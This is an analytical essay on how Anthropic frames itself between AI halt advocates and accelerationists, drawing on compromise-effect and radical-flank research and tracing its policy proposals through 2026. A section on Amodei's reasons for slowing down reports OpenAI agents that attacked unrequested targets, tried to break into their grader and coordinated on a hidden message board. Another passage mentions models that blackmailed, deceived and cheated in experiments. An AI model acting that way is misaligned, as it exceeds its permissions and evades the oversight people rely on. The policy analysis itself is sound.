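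For the calculators, he changed the range of models on offer. Models with more functions were also more likely to need repair. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair was chosen 48% of the time when it was the middle option of three, but only 26% of the time when it was at one end.

The battery experiment is closer to the argument about AI because some of its options were unavailable. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. When they saw only those two, 43% took the 14-hour battery. That share rose to 60% when they also read about an unavailable 16-hour battery, and fell to 34% when the unavailable battery was at the other extreme, lasting 10 hours. Amodei calls a halt infeasible, but if people judge policies the way these students judged batteries, an infeasible halt could still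 make his own proposal look moderate.

Simonson expected people to choose the middle option more often if they had to defend their choice to others, as legislators do. In a pilot with 147 students they did, but in the main study the difference was 2.6 points and not statistically significant, so there is no firm reason to think officials are more susceptible than private readers.

### When the middle gains less

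Simonson and Tversky expect the effect to be weaker for people with settled preferences, such as a shopper who always buys the same brand. Someone who has argued about AI for a decade is unlikely to be swayed by one more option, but someone who has barely thought about AI policy might judge a position by comparing it with the others presented.

The middle option also doesn't always take support from both ends. When Simonson and Tversky offered students a choice between a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one, they split 51% to 49%. When a $64.99 model was added, the cheapest player's share fell to 9%, while the most expensive kept 43%. Simonson and Tversky speculate that people avoid the lowest quality more than the highest price because quality is the purpose of buying a cassette player and price is only the means.

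The same thing might happen with AI. If voters see safety as the purpose of AI policy and slower progress as the sacrifice it requires, a moderate proposal could destroy support for accelerationists while halt advocates keep nearly all of theirs. If voters see prosperity as the purpose, halt advocates could lose support instead. So a company that describes two extremes can't assume that both will lose support.

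An option can also look moderate without much contrast to the alternatives. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) is about how the balance among an option's own qualities affects whether people see it as extreme. Anthropic describes itself as both careful and commercially successful, which might sound balanced even to someone who has never heard of halt advocates.

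Choosing the middle may be sensible. *Extending Compromise Models* recounts an argument by Zettelmeyer and co-authors (1997) that shoppers are often unsure how much they value a feature but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. They can infer what other people want from the range on sale, so someone who takes an average number of photographs can reasonably buy a mid-range camera.

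That inference is only as reliable as the range of options behind it. A shop has to stock what customers will buy, so its range is some evidence of what they want. The range of views in an essay is weaker evidence of what well-informed people think, because the writer can choose which opponents to describe and how extreme to make them seem.

A related finding, the attraction effect, has been hard to reproduce. In this effect, people become more likely to choose an option when someone adds another that is plainly worse than it. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) tested both the attraction and compromise effects outside consumer choice. Other researchers later tried to reproduce Trueblood's attraction result and two of Simonson and Tversky's, and failed each time. These failures concern only the attraction effect, but they are a reason for some caution about the compromise effect, because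 much of the evidence for it comes from the same kind of experiment, in which people compare a few products on two features.

Choosing a policy also differs from shopping. A buyer gets the camera they chose, but a voter lives under whichever policy wins. Voters may therefore support a proposal they don't much like because it has a better chance of winning. Simonson mentions that Sattath found the attraction effect when people compared job candidates, which is somewhat closer to an election, but that effect is the one researchers have since questioned.

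### The radical flank effect

The idea of a radical flank effect comes from the sociologist Herbert Haines, who in 1984 published a study of donations between 1957 and 1970 to civil rights organisations, seven of them according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, reports that Haines found white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP, whereas many people had believed that radical Black groups provoked a white backlash. Social Change Lab counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the more radical organisations, which shows that the term is relative.

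In a later book, Haines extended the argument to legislation. The civil rights laws met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the National Urban League, such as integrated schools and protection for Black voters. He took this as a sign that officials facing both radical and moderate demands had chosen the moderate ones. A reviewer in Southern Changes couldn't tell how he had chosen which organisations to include. That is a serious problem because adding or dropping a group can change who counts as moderate.

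It is also hard to separate cause from effect in historical cases. A radical group may help a moderate one, but a group that is losing members to a successful moderate rival may also turn to radical tactics to get noticed. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments to avoid this problem.

In the larger study, 1,656 Americans read about two climate groups. Everyone read the same description of Global Warming Warning, which lobbies, petitions and demonstrates peacefully. The description of the other group, Climate Action Today, varied in its tactics and demands. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. They wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, or to end all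 fossil fuel use within one year. Participants then rated their support for Global Warming Warning out of 100.

| Climate Action Today's tactics | Support for Global Warming Warning when Climate Action Today's demands were moderate | Support when its demands were radical |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Destructive | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Destructive tactics by Climate Action Today raised average support for Global Warming Warning from 69.3 to 73.2. People also became more willing to sign Global Warming Warning's petition or attend one of its events. Climate Action Today's demands made no detectable difference to any of these ratings.

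The other experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. Average support for the moderate group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale when other activists in the movement blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks in blood and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In both experiments the gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small but might matter in a close vote.

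Simpson and colleagues think the contrast made the moderate group seem less radical, which led people to identify with it more and therefore support it more. Participants' answers fit this explanation. But the experiments varied only the radical group's behaviour and goals, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence that support rises.

### Radical demands do less than radical tactics

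Radical demands made the groups that held them unpopular. In the animal rights experiment, support for a group was 4.46 if it wanted to improve factory farms and 2.53 if it wanted to end all human consumption of animals. Radical tactics reduced support for a group less, from 3.94 to 2.99, but they raised support for People Against Cruelty to Animals. Radical demands led people to identify with that organization slightly more but not to support it more, and in the climate experiment they increased neither identification nor support.

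Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust a group's actions more than its stated goals, since groups write their mission statements to look good. Alternatively, violence may frighten people more directly than a distant goal does.

Amodei's dispute with halt advocates is mostly about what they demand, rather than their tactics. Halt advocates have made their case through an open letter, a book and a bill in Congress. Even Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes referred to force by governments, not by activists. If the result for radical demands holds for AI, a radical proposal could make halt advocates unpopular without helping Anthropic much.

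The camera study seems to point the other way, because the expensive camera changed people's choices even though no tactics were involved. But Simonson and Tversky made people choose one option from a set, while Simpson and colleagues had them rate each group separately. A radical proposal can leave someone's opinion of a moderate one unchanged and still make them more likely to pick it when they have to choose. The contrast with a halt might therefore matter more in a vote between bills than in an opinion poll about Anthropic.

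### Evidence from real protests, and cases of harm

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed the public for Social Change Lab just before and just after the campaign, and 1,415 people answered both times. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the research in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to the Lab. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth.

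A United Nations climate summit overlapped with the protests and could have raised support for any environmental group. The Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, whereas one might expect both associations if the summit explained all the results.

Going by the Lab's figures, the protests seem to explain only part of the rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. This calculation is crude, but the summit could explain much of the rest.

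The gain didn't extend to the policies that both groups want. In the Lab's data, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, although that could be chance. There were weak signs that sceptics had become more hostile and sympathisers more enthusiastic.

*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from experiments using fake newspaper articles about protests. When 485 people read about a British campaign over sustainable food at a university, the presence of a radical flank made the moderates more popular. When 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking, it made the radicals less popular instead, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly.

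In six other experiments, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest hurt movements by making people identify less with their causes, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. These results are compatible with those of the 2022 experiments, which Feinberg and Willer also worked on, because the six experiments measured feelings about the protesting movement rather than about a separate moderate group within it.

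More recent work by Jarren Nylund and colleagues is more reassuring for activists. They studied 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. They found that disruptive climate protest alienates people from the protesters, but found no evidence that it reduces support for the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

The effect probably depends largely on whether the public can tell the moderates from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that having people read about one group right after the other made a contrast more likely. They expect moderates who publicly distance themselves from the radicals to gain more. If the movement's opponents persuade people that the two are one group, the gain could shrink or turn into a loss.

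### Companies that deal with moderate activists

In all of these studies, the moderates who might gain belong to the movement. Haines asked whether the NAACP gained from radical activism, not whether segregated businesses did. Anthropic is one of the companies that halt advocates want to stop, so how companies fare when activists target them is also relevant.

The researcher Kate Odziemkowska compiled a record of dealings between 500 large American companies and 136 environmental organisations from 1988 to 2012. The Rotman School of Management reports more than 1,800 clashes and 357 partnerships. Companies partnered more often with moderate organisations, which wanted to reform existing practices, than with radical ones, which wanted to replace whole systems. This is consistent with radicals pushing companies towards moderates, but companies might choose moderates even if there were no radicals,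 because moderates are easier to work with.

*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* comes closest to testing that push, using a mathematical model and an online experiment. It involves two activists, one who confronts companies and one who cooperates with them, and two companies, one that cares only about profit and one that regulates itself. Companies offered the cooperative activist more when the confrontational one could do more harm, partly to avoid becoming a target. The activists also favoured the company that regulated itself. If the same pattern holds in AI, pressure from halt advocates should make reformers more valuable partners to developers, and activists should treat a developer with voluntary safety rules more gently than one without them.

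Partnering with activists doesn't prove that a company has changed its behavior. Católica Lisbon describes research on patents related to activists' causes. Companies that activists attacked mostly made small improvements to what they already did, while companies that cooperated with activists produced more original inventions. Both effects were weaker when a company began cooperating only after an attack. The researchers suggest that some of these companies wanted legitimacy more than they wanted to learn.

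This is relevant to the charge that Anthropic absorbs reform, but the connection is easy to overstate. A company might cooperate after an attack because it found the attack convincing, and a lack of new patents wouldn't rule that out.

The moderates also take a risk when they work with companies. Odziemkowska (2022), in *Frenemies*, points out that companies and nonprofits depend on different audiences, who may dislike seeing them work together. According to Chicago Booth's *2017 - 18 Year in Review*, Pontikes and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found that activist groups that had worked with BP before its oil spill lost donations afterward. A reform group that works with an AI developer might lend the developer credibility and then suffer for an accident the group had no power to prevent.

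### How far the findings apply to AI developers

None of these experiments used a message from an AI company. The studies of companies measured offers, partnerships, patents and donations, not whether the public came to see a company as more reasonable. Applying these findings to Anthropic therefore involves some guesswork, starting with what kind of organisation it is.

If the public sees Anthropic as an ordinary company under pressure, radical activism should mainly benefit reformers who want outside checks. People might come to see mandatory testing as a sensible alternative to a ban. Anthropic would gain only indirectly, by working with those reformers or adopting some of what they ask for.

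But Anthropic also resembles a moderate group within the movement. Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside some of the people who want a halt, and his company employs many researchers who worry about the same dangers. Simpson and colleagues think flank effects might spread to neighbouring movements, since most people are only vaguely aware of where one movement ends and another begins. On this view, Amodei's criticism of "doomerism" should help Anthropic by publicly distancing it from halt advocates. Accelerationists who call Anthropic's staff doomers reduce that distance by encouraging people to group them with halt advocates.

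Both descriptions are partly right, and audiences may see Anthropic differently. A senator who wants to ban superintelligence probably sees the company as a target, while an investor who wants no rules may see it as a moderate wing of the safety movement.

The compromise effect is easier to apply because it doesn't require Anthropic to belong to any movement. In the camera study, the most expensive camera helped the middle one against the cheapest. By analogy, mentioning accelerationists should help Anthropic against halt advocates, and vice versa. The reckless alternative in Amodei's contrast would then do more to discredit a halt than his remarks on doomerism. Those remarks could still do damage by persuading people that halt advocates are irrational, but that is a different process from the compromise effect.

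The options a speaker leaves out could matter as much. If the only choices are no restraint, Anthropic's approach and a halt, then Anthropic is in the middle. If a bill that requires approval before every release takes the place of "no restraint", Anthropic is at the lax end of the range. Simonson's 16-function calculator lost nearly half its share after a similar shift. So reformers have good reason to object when a debate includes only two extremes and one developer, even if the description of each extreme is fair.

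The effect may be weaker for AI than for cameras. The students had no reason to suspect that the researchers wanted to sell them the 3000i, but readers know that Amodei's company sells AI, so some will discount what he writes about his critics. His critics also reply, so people who follow the debate get more than one description of the options. Still, Simonson and Tversky note that salespeople routinely point to one product to make another look like a bargain, and customers presumably know that salespeople want to sell.

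Researchers could test much of this fairly cheaply. They could show everyone the same developer's proposal and randomly vary whether it appears alone, with a halt advocate's position, with an accelerationist's position, or with both. Participants would choose between the proposal and each rival, and rate the proposal on its own. If the compromise effect applies, adding an accelerationist's position should increase the proposal's lead over a halt, even when the halt advocate's arguments appear in full and in the advocate's own words. Another version could add a reformer's bill. Telling only half the participants that an AI company wrote the proposal would show how much they discount it because of its source.

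## How Anthropic's middle position changed from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has placed itself between excessive caution and recklessness since 2023, but its recommendations have changed several times. The table gives its position at six points. The 2023 entries come from *Core Views on AI Safety*, which the company published that March, and Amodei's July testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The 2026 entries come from Amodei's four essays, the first of which appeared on 26 January (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*).

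| Date | Rejected as too much | Rejected as too little | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Keeping away from the most capable models, which safety researchers need to study | Releasing powerful models without outside tests | Safety research on frontier models, and tests that new models must pass before release |
| 2024–2025 | Detailed safety rules written before the risks were clear | No rules, or company safety plans with no legal force | Laws making developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents |
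| January 2026 | "Stopping or even substantially slowing" AI | Denying that AI poses risks | Voluntary action by companies, and "limited rules while we learn" |
| June 2026 | Regulating AI like nuclear material already | Disclosure alone | Mandatory testing, and a government power to block releases |
| September 2026 | Halting training or technical progress | Spending on safety without slowing down | Slower capability gains, under a three-step plan |
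| November 2026 | Stopping or pausing AI | Self-regulation by companies, or legal liability alone | Five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

Between January and September, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to making a slowdown his main demand. In September he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The reversal is smaller than it sounds. In January he had already made the minor concession that democracies could slow down slightly if they denied advanced chips to autocracies, and in September he still opposed halting training.

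### From testing to disclosure and back

In *Core Views* (2023), Anthropic argued that it had to work with powerful models because researchers couldn't study many safety problems on weak ones. It also said it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it could imagine recommending a halt, depending on what it learned. If safety turned out to be extremely hard, the company expected to sound the alarm. In a slightly less hopeless case, it thought the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on the problem.

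In his Senate testimony that July, Amodei called for fairly demanding rules. He compared AI models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed, and said new models should have to pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before release. He also warned that the science of testing was immature and asked the government to fund it.

By 2025 Anthropic was asking for less. In its February statement on the Paris AI summit, it asked governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans and to "facilitate" the measurement of security risks, partly through outside evaluators. Under such rules, a developer could still release a model after publishing an alarming result about it.

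In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives two reasons for this preference. One is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law later. The other reason is political. He writes of transparency laws, chip export controls and data collection, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

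If disclosure was the right policy, Anthropic was correct to ask for no more, but if it was only the most anyone could get, the company asked for less than it thought necessary. Amodei's 2023 testimony counts a little against the first explanation, because he knew then that testing was immature and still asked for mandatory tests.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again compared AI to aircraft. He proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies planes, with mandatory testing of models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that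 he thought President Trump's executive order on AI didn't go far enough. But he also warned against getting "ahead of ourselves" with the stricter controls that might suit an AI as dangerous as nuclear material.

### The three-step pacing plan

Three months later Amodei wanted more than tests. Amodei set out three steps in his September essay, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

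1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei suggests METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and compares the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
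2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

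The steps depend on one another more than their loose ordering implies. A company that promises to slow down gains an advantage by breaking the promise, so its rivals need a way to check, and Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. But evaluators alone wouldn't slow anything, because a company could let them in, satisfy them and keep its original schedule.

When Amodei restated the plan in November, he described the second step as governments and industry setting the pace together. In September it had been mainly an agreement among companies with government help. He also added export controls to the third step, so that the United States would seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips.

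### The five principles

The November essay proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. The details below come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The Hot Air commentary is hostile, but its outline of the proposals closely matches the Japanese report.

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would publicly disclose serious incidents, but could show sensitive material to regulators or evaluators without publishing it.
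2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, its training or its use inside the company, following a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier companies would have to admit them. The evaluators could be government staff or come from licensed private organisations.
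4. **A speed limit.** Developers would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Safety and security research would probably be exempt.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would set levels of capability and the safety and security standards that go with each. It could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a level without meeting the standards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

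The second and fifth principles both let an agency block a model, but on different grounds. Suppose a new model is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, but testers find no sign that it would do so unprompted. An agency might struggle to show an unacceptable risk under the second principle. Under the fifth, it would only have to show that the developer's protection against theft fell short of the standard for a model that capable.

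This goes well beyond Amodei's position in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block only deployment. Many of the dangers he now emphasises could arise before a model reaches any customer, since thieves can steal an unreleased model and its developer can use it to build a successor.

Amodei's position on state law also shifted. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework the company published in June would have let states regulate matters "outside the specific safety functions a federal law covers", which implies that federal law would override state law on those functions. In a November passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they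 followed the rules.

thezvi supports both of these positions but doubts that the first two principles would have much force. Leading developers already test their models, and he can't see how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company wouldn't manage to game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a separate compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules tying safeguards to capabilities. His complaint is really about who judges the reports, and a power to block models is only as good as that judgement.

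Amodei says the law is aimed entirely or disproportionately at frontier companies. But according to Hot Air, sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷. If so, the law would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power of the leading ones. The Sanders and Casar ban bill uses the same 10²⁵ threshold.

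### What a waiting period would do

The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments with some help from AI. In the second, AI does most of the work under supervision. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human involvement. He thinks the industry is in the second stage. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling the third "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

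Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A little arithmetic makes the comparison clearer. Suppose developers need *T* days to build each generation of models, and a rule adds a wait of *W* days before the newest model can help with the next. Generations then arrive every *T* + *W* days, and the pace of progress falls by

W / (T + W)

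| Time to build a generation | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 30 days | 32% | 67% | 75% |

A fixed wait therefore has little effect while people still set the pace, but a large one if AI begins producing new generations within weeks, which is roughly how a control rod should work. These figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, and a model that only helps people isn't needed for every step.

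Anthropic's experimental wait is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei said it could grow over time. Häggström finds the wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He makes what he considers the optimistic assumption that, once self-improvement takes off, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level. On that assumption, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants in law, would add 360 to 540 days. That is about the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The proposed law would therefore roughly meet Amodei's own aim, but the voluntary wait would fall far short of it.

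A company that waited 90 days alone might fall behind its rivals. That risk is a fair reason for the gap, and also a reason to judge Anthropic more by how hard it pushes for the law than by the 14 days.

### How pacing differs from a pause

Under a pause, developers stop training models above some level until a date passes or someone decides they may continue, whereas under pacing they continue unless they fail to meet a condition. In September Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means giving companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have.

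Anthropic's conduct in November fits that description. Early in the month it released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* noted. It then held back further general releases until it could detect misuse better. It also put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model, but Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale research continued. The company says it will wait longer if the safeguards aren't good enough in January.

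Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following. Moving researchers slows capability work and speeds up safety work, while a ban on training wouldn't do both by itself. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

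Amodei rejects a pause by name, but he is asking for a law that could produce one. As written, the fifth principle comes close to a conditional pause, because an agency could stop all developers for as long as none of them could meet the standards for the next level of capability. Anthropic made a similar conditional promise in 2023, when it said it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Whether the law led to a pause in practice would depend on how strict the standards were and whether the agency enforced them.

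The length of the slowdown is also a problem for pacing. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown could gain a year or two without giving up America's lead, but also that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If democracies alone slowed down by a full year, they would use up that lead, unless export controls held China back by about as much or China slowed down too. The plan therefore depends on at least part of its third step working, and Amodei admits that some steps may be much harder than others.

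### Amodei's two reasons for slowing down

Amodei wrote in September that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. He worried that the systems could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them.

The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had been using what amounted to a shared message board for months, and OpenAI discovered this only after the attack.

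The attack did little damage and hurt nobody, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not present this as a calculation, and it assumes that models will become much more capable without becoming better behaved. He says the problem is not OpenAI's alone, since similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

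The incident is a better argument for outside evaluators than for slowing down. OpenAI overlooked the message board for months, and someone with access and no stake in the product might have noticed it. Slower progress would have helped only if OpenAI had used the extra time to watch its agents more closely. The acceleration is a stronger reason to slow down, because a developer that gets a stronger model every few weeks has less time to study each one, however good its evaluators are.

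### Did Anthropic respond to new evidence?

If Anthropic changed its position because of new evidence of danger, its recommendations should have become stricter soon after important discoveries, and the new measures should fit the dangers found. Ideally, Amodei would also have said beforehand what would change his mind.

In January, Amodei said that much stronger rules should depend on stronger evidence of danger. In June, he cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks, and asked for mandatory testing. In September, he cited faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack, and asked for evaluators and a slower pace. These measures match the dangers fairly well, but his January condition was so vague that he could have declared it met at almost any time.

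The faster progress is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had predicted it. In January he wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work and that the feedback loop was "gathering steam month by month". Someone who expects an observation should already have allowed for most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in January he thought there was an 80% chance of seeing such an acceleration by autumn. Suppose that if he saw it he would be 70% sure that slowing down was necessary, and otherwise 20% sure. His confidence in January should then have been

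0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

Seeing the acceleration would raise it only from 60% to 70%. The Hugging Face attack presumably surprised him more, so it should account for more of his change of mind.

In January Amodei objected to slowing because he thought it couldn't be done. Learning that AI is more dangerous makes slowing more desirable, but it doesn't make China or a rival company more willing to slow. In September he added that current models, unlike those of 2023, are worth taking time to study. But his January essay had already described models that blackmailed, deceived and cheated in experiments, so they were worth studying then too.

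### Did Anthropic keep its place between moving camps?

On another reading, Anthropic mostly tries to stay between the two camps, and its recommendations change when the camps do. If so, it would ask for stricter measures when halt advocates become bolder and looser ones when accelerationists are winning, even if the evidence supports the opposite.

Anthropic's retreat from testing to disclosure is easier to explain as an effort to look moderate than as a response to the evidence. Between 2023 and 2025 AI became more capable and the evidence of misbehaviour grew, so a company following the evidence alone should have asked for stricter rules. Anthropic asked for milder ones while, by Amodei's account, political interest was shifting from AI's risks to its opportunities. He more or less conceded that politics influenced the request when he remarked on what had felt possible. However, asking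 for rules that could pass is ordinary lobbying, and a company can do it without caring about looking moderate.

The changes in 2026 also followed shifts among both halt advocates and accelerationists. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed their moratorium on data centres in March, before Amodei's June essay, and Sanders announced the proposed ban on superintelligence nine days before Amodei's September essay. On the accelerationist side, Trump's executive order had given the government a somewhat larger role in AI. Nine days is very little time to plan a commitment to outside evaluators, so the proposed ban probably had little influence on the plan, though it may have affected when Amodei published it.

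Anthropic's place relative to halt advocates was not constant, as it clearly moved towards them faster than they moved away. The seven positions listed at the start, from no special rules (1) to a lasting ban (7), give a rough measure of this. Anthropic's strictest recommendation went from about 2 (disclosure) to 5 (limits on pace) between January and November 2026. The most prominent halt demand went from 6 (the temporary pause of 2023) to 7. The gap therefore shrank from about four places to two, though the steps aren't equal in size and someone else might number them differently.

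Anthropic's position between the two camps has moved. It still describes itself as the alternative to two mistakes, but the policy it defends in those terms has gone from publishing test results to letting an agency stop a training run. A reader who knows only that Anthropic is "in the middle" can't tell which of these policies it wants.

### The share offering

Anthropic filed a draft for its share offering in early June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* at about the same time. The September essay came about ten weeks before the shares began trading, and the November essay came 11 days after trading began.

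People who suspect a connection may mean that Anthropic used talk of safety to attract investors. If so, the talk should have peaked before the listing and faded once the company had raised the money. Instead, Amodei's demands became stricter after the listing, when a law that could block his next model would cost his new shareholders money.

Alternatively, the company may have saved its most expensive proposals until after it had sold the shares. The November date fits this, and the five principles are stricter than anything before them. But Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, when investors could still decide not to buy. Anthropic also repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. American securities law limits what a company can publish while it is selling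 shares, which could also explain why a detailed essay had to wait.

The share price is weak evidence of how investors judged Anthropic's position. Parekh reports that the stock had dipped below its offering price of $83 in the week before the November essay and was up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day. But Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs, which Claude helped it write faster. Mynavi News reports that this passage drew attention while shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors may have bought Anthropic shares because the passage advertised Claude's abilities.

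Some critics doubt that the delay was deliberate. A post that Hot Air reproduces claims that Anthropic missed its own schedule and presented this as restraint. If so, Amodei was excusing a six-week delay, but that would hardly explain why he asked for a law that could make his own company wait much longer.

### Pressure from staff, critics and Congress

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the week before the September essay and warned that AI could kill all humans. The timing suggests that his departure may have made the essay more urgent, but it is unlikely to have determined the essay's contents. Amodei doesn't give the resignation as one of his two reasons, and a plan with three steps and a commitment on evaluators was probably under way before Coxon left.

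Anthropic has reason to worry about losing people like him. Amodei writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If researchers' choices put that much pressure on Anthropic's rivals, a researcher who leaves in protest should put pressure on Anthropic too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally.

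Political pressure is easier to see in the November essay, which came out as Democrats prepared to take over both chambers of Congress in January. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, and an outline of a bill is most useful when a new Congress might soon pass one. The change on state law fits this explanation too, since a company has less need to offer limits on state regulation when the bill's writers don't want them. The November proposals also go further than the voluntary accord Amodei signed with Trump at the end of September, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

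The most important pressure may have come from employees across the industry. In July the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked people to prepare for a possible slowdown. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories from frontier AI companies, 267 of them anonymous. Amodei took his phrase from the statement and linked to it in September. By then, thezvi writes, the news about OpenAI's agents had left many people far more alarmed.

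The statement may explain why Amodei stopped thinking that a slowdown was impossible, which evidence about AI did not explain. More than a thousand people who build these systems at competing companies had said they were willing to prepare for one. Their willingness was evidence about whether a slowdown was feasible, and it was also pressure from the people a developer most needs to keep. Amodei could reasonably have responded to both.

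## What happened to the demands of reformers

When a company gives its critics part of what they asked for, they may have won something, or the company may have quieted them while giving up little. The sociologist Philip Selznick described the second possibility in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal dam and electricity agency in the American South. The agency gave some of the powerful local interests it faced a part in its work. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure" of an organisation to avert a threat to it. Critics who say that Anthropic absorbs reform make roughly this charge.

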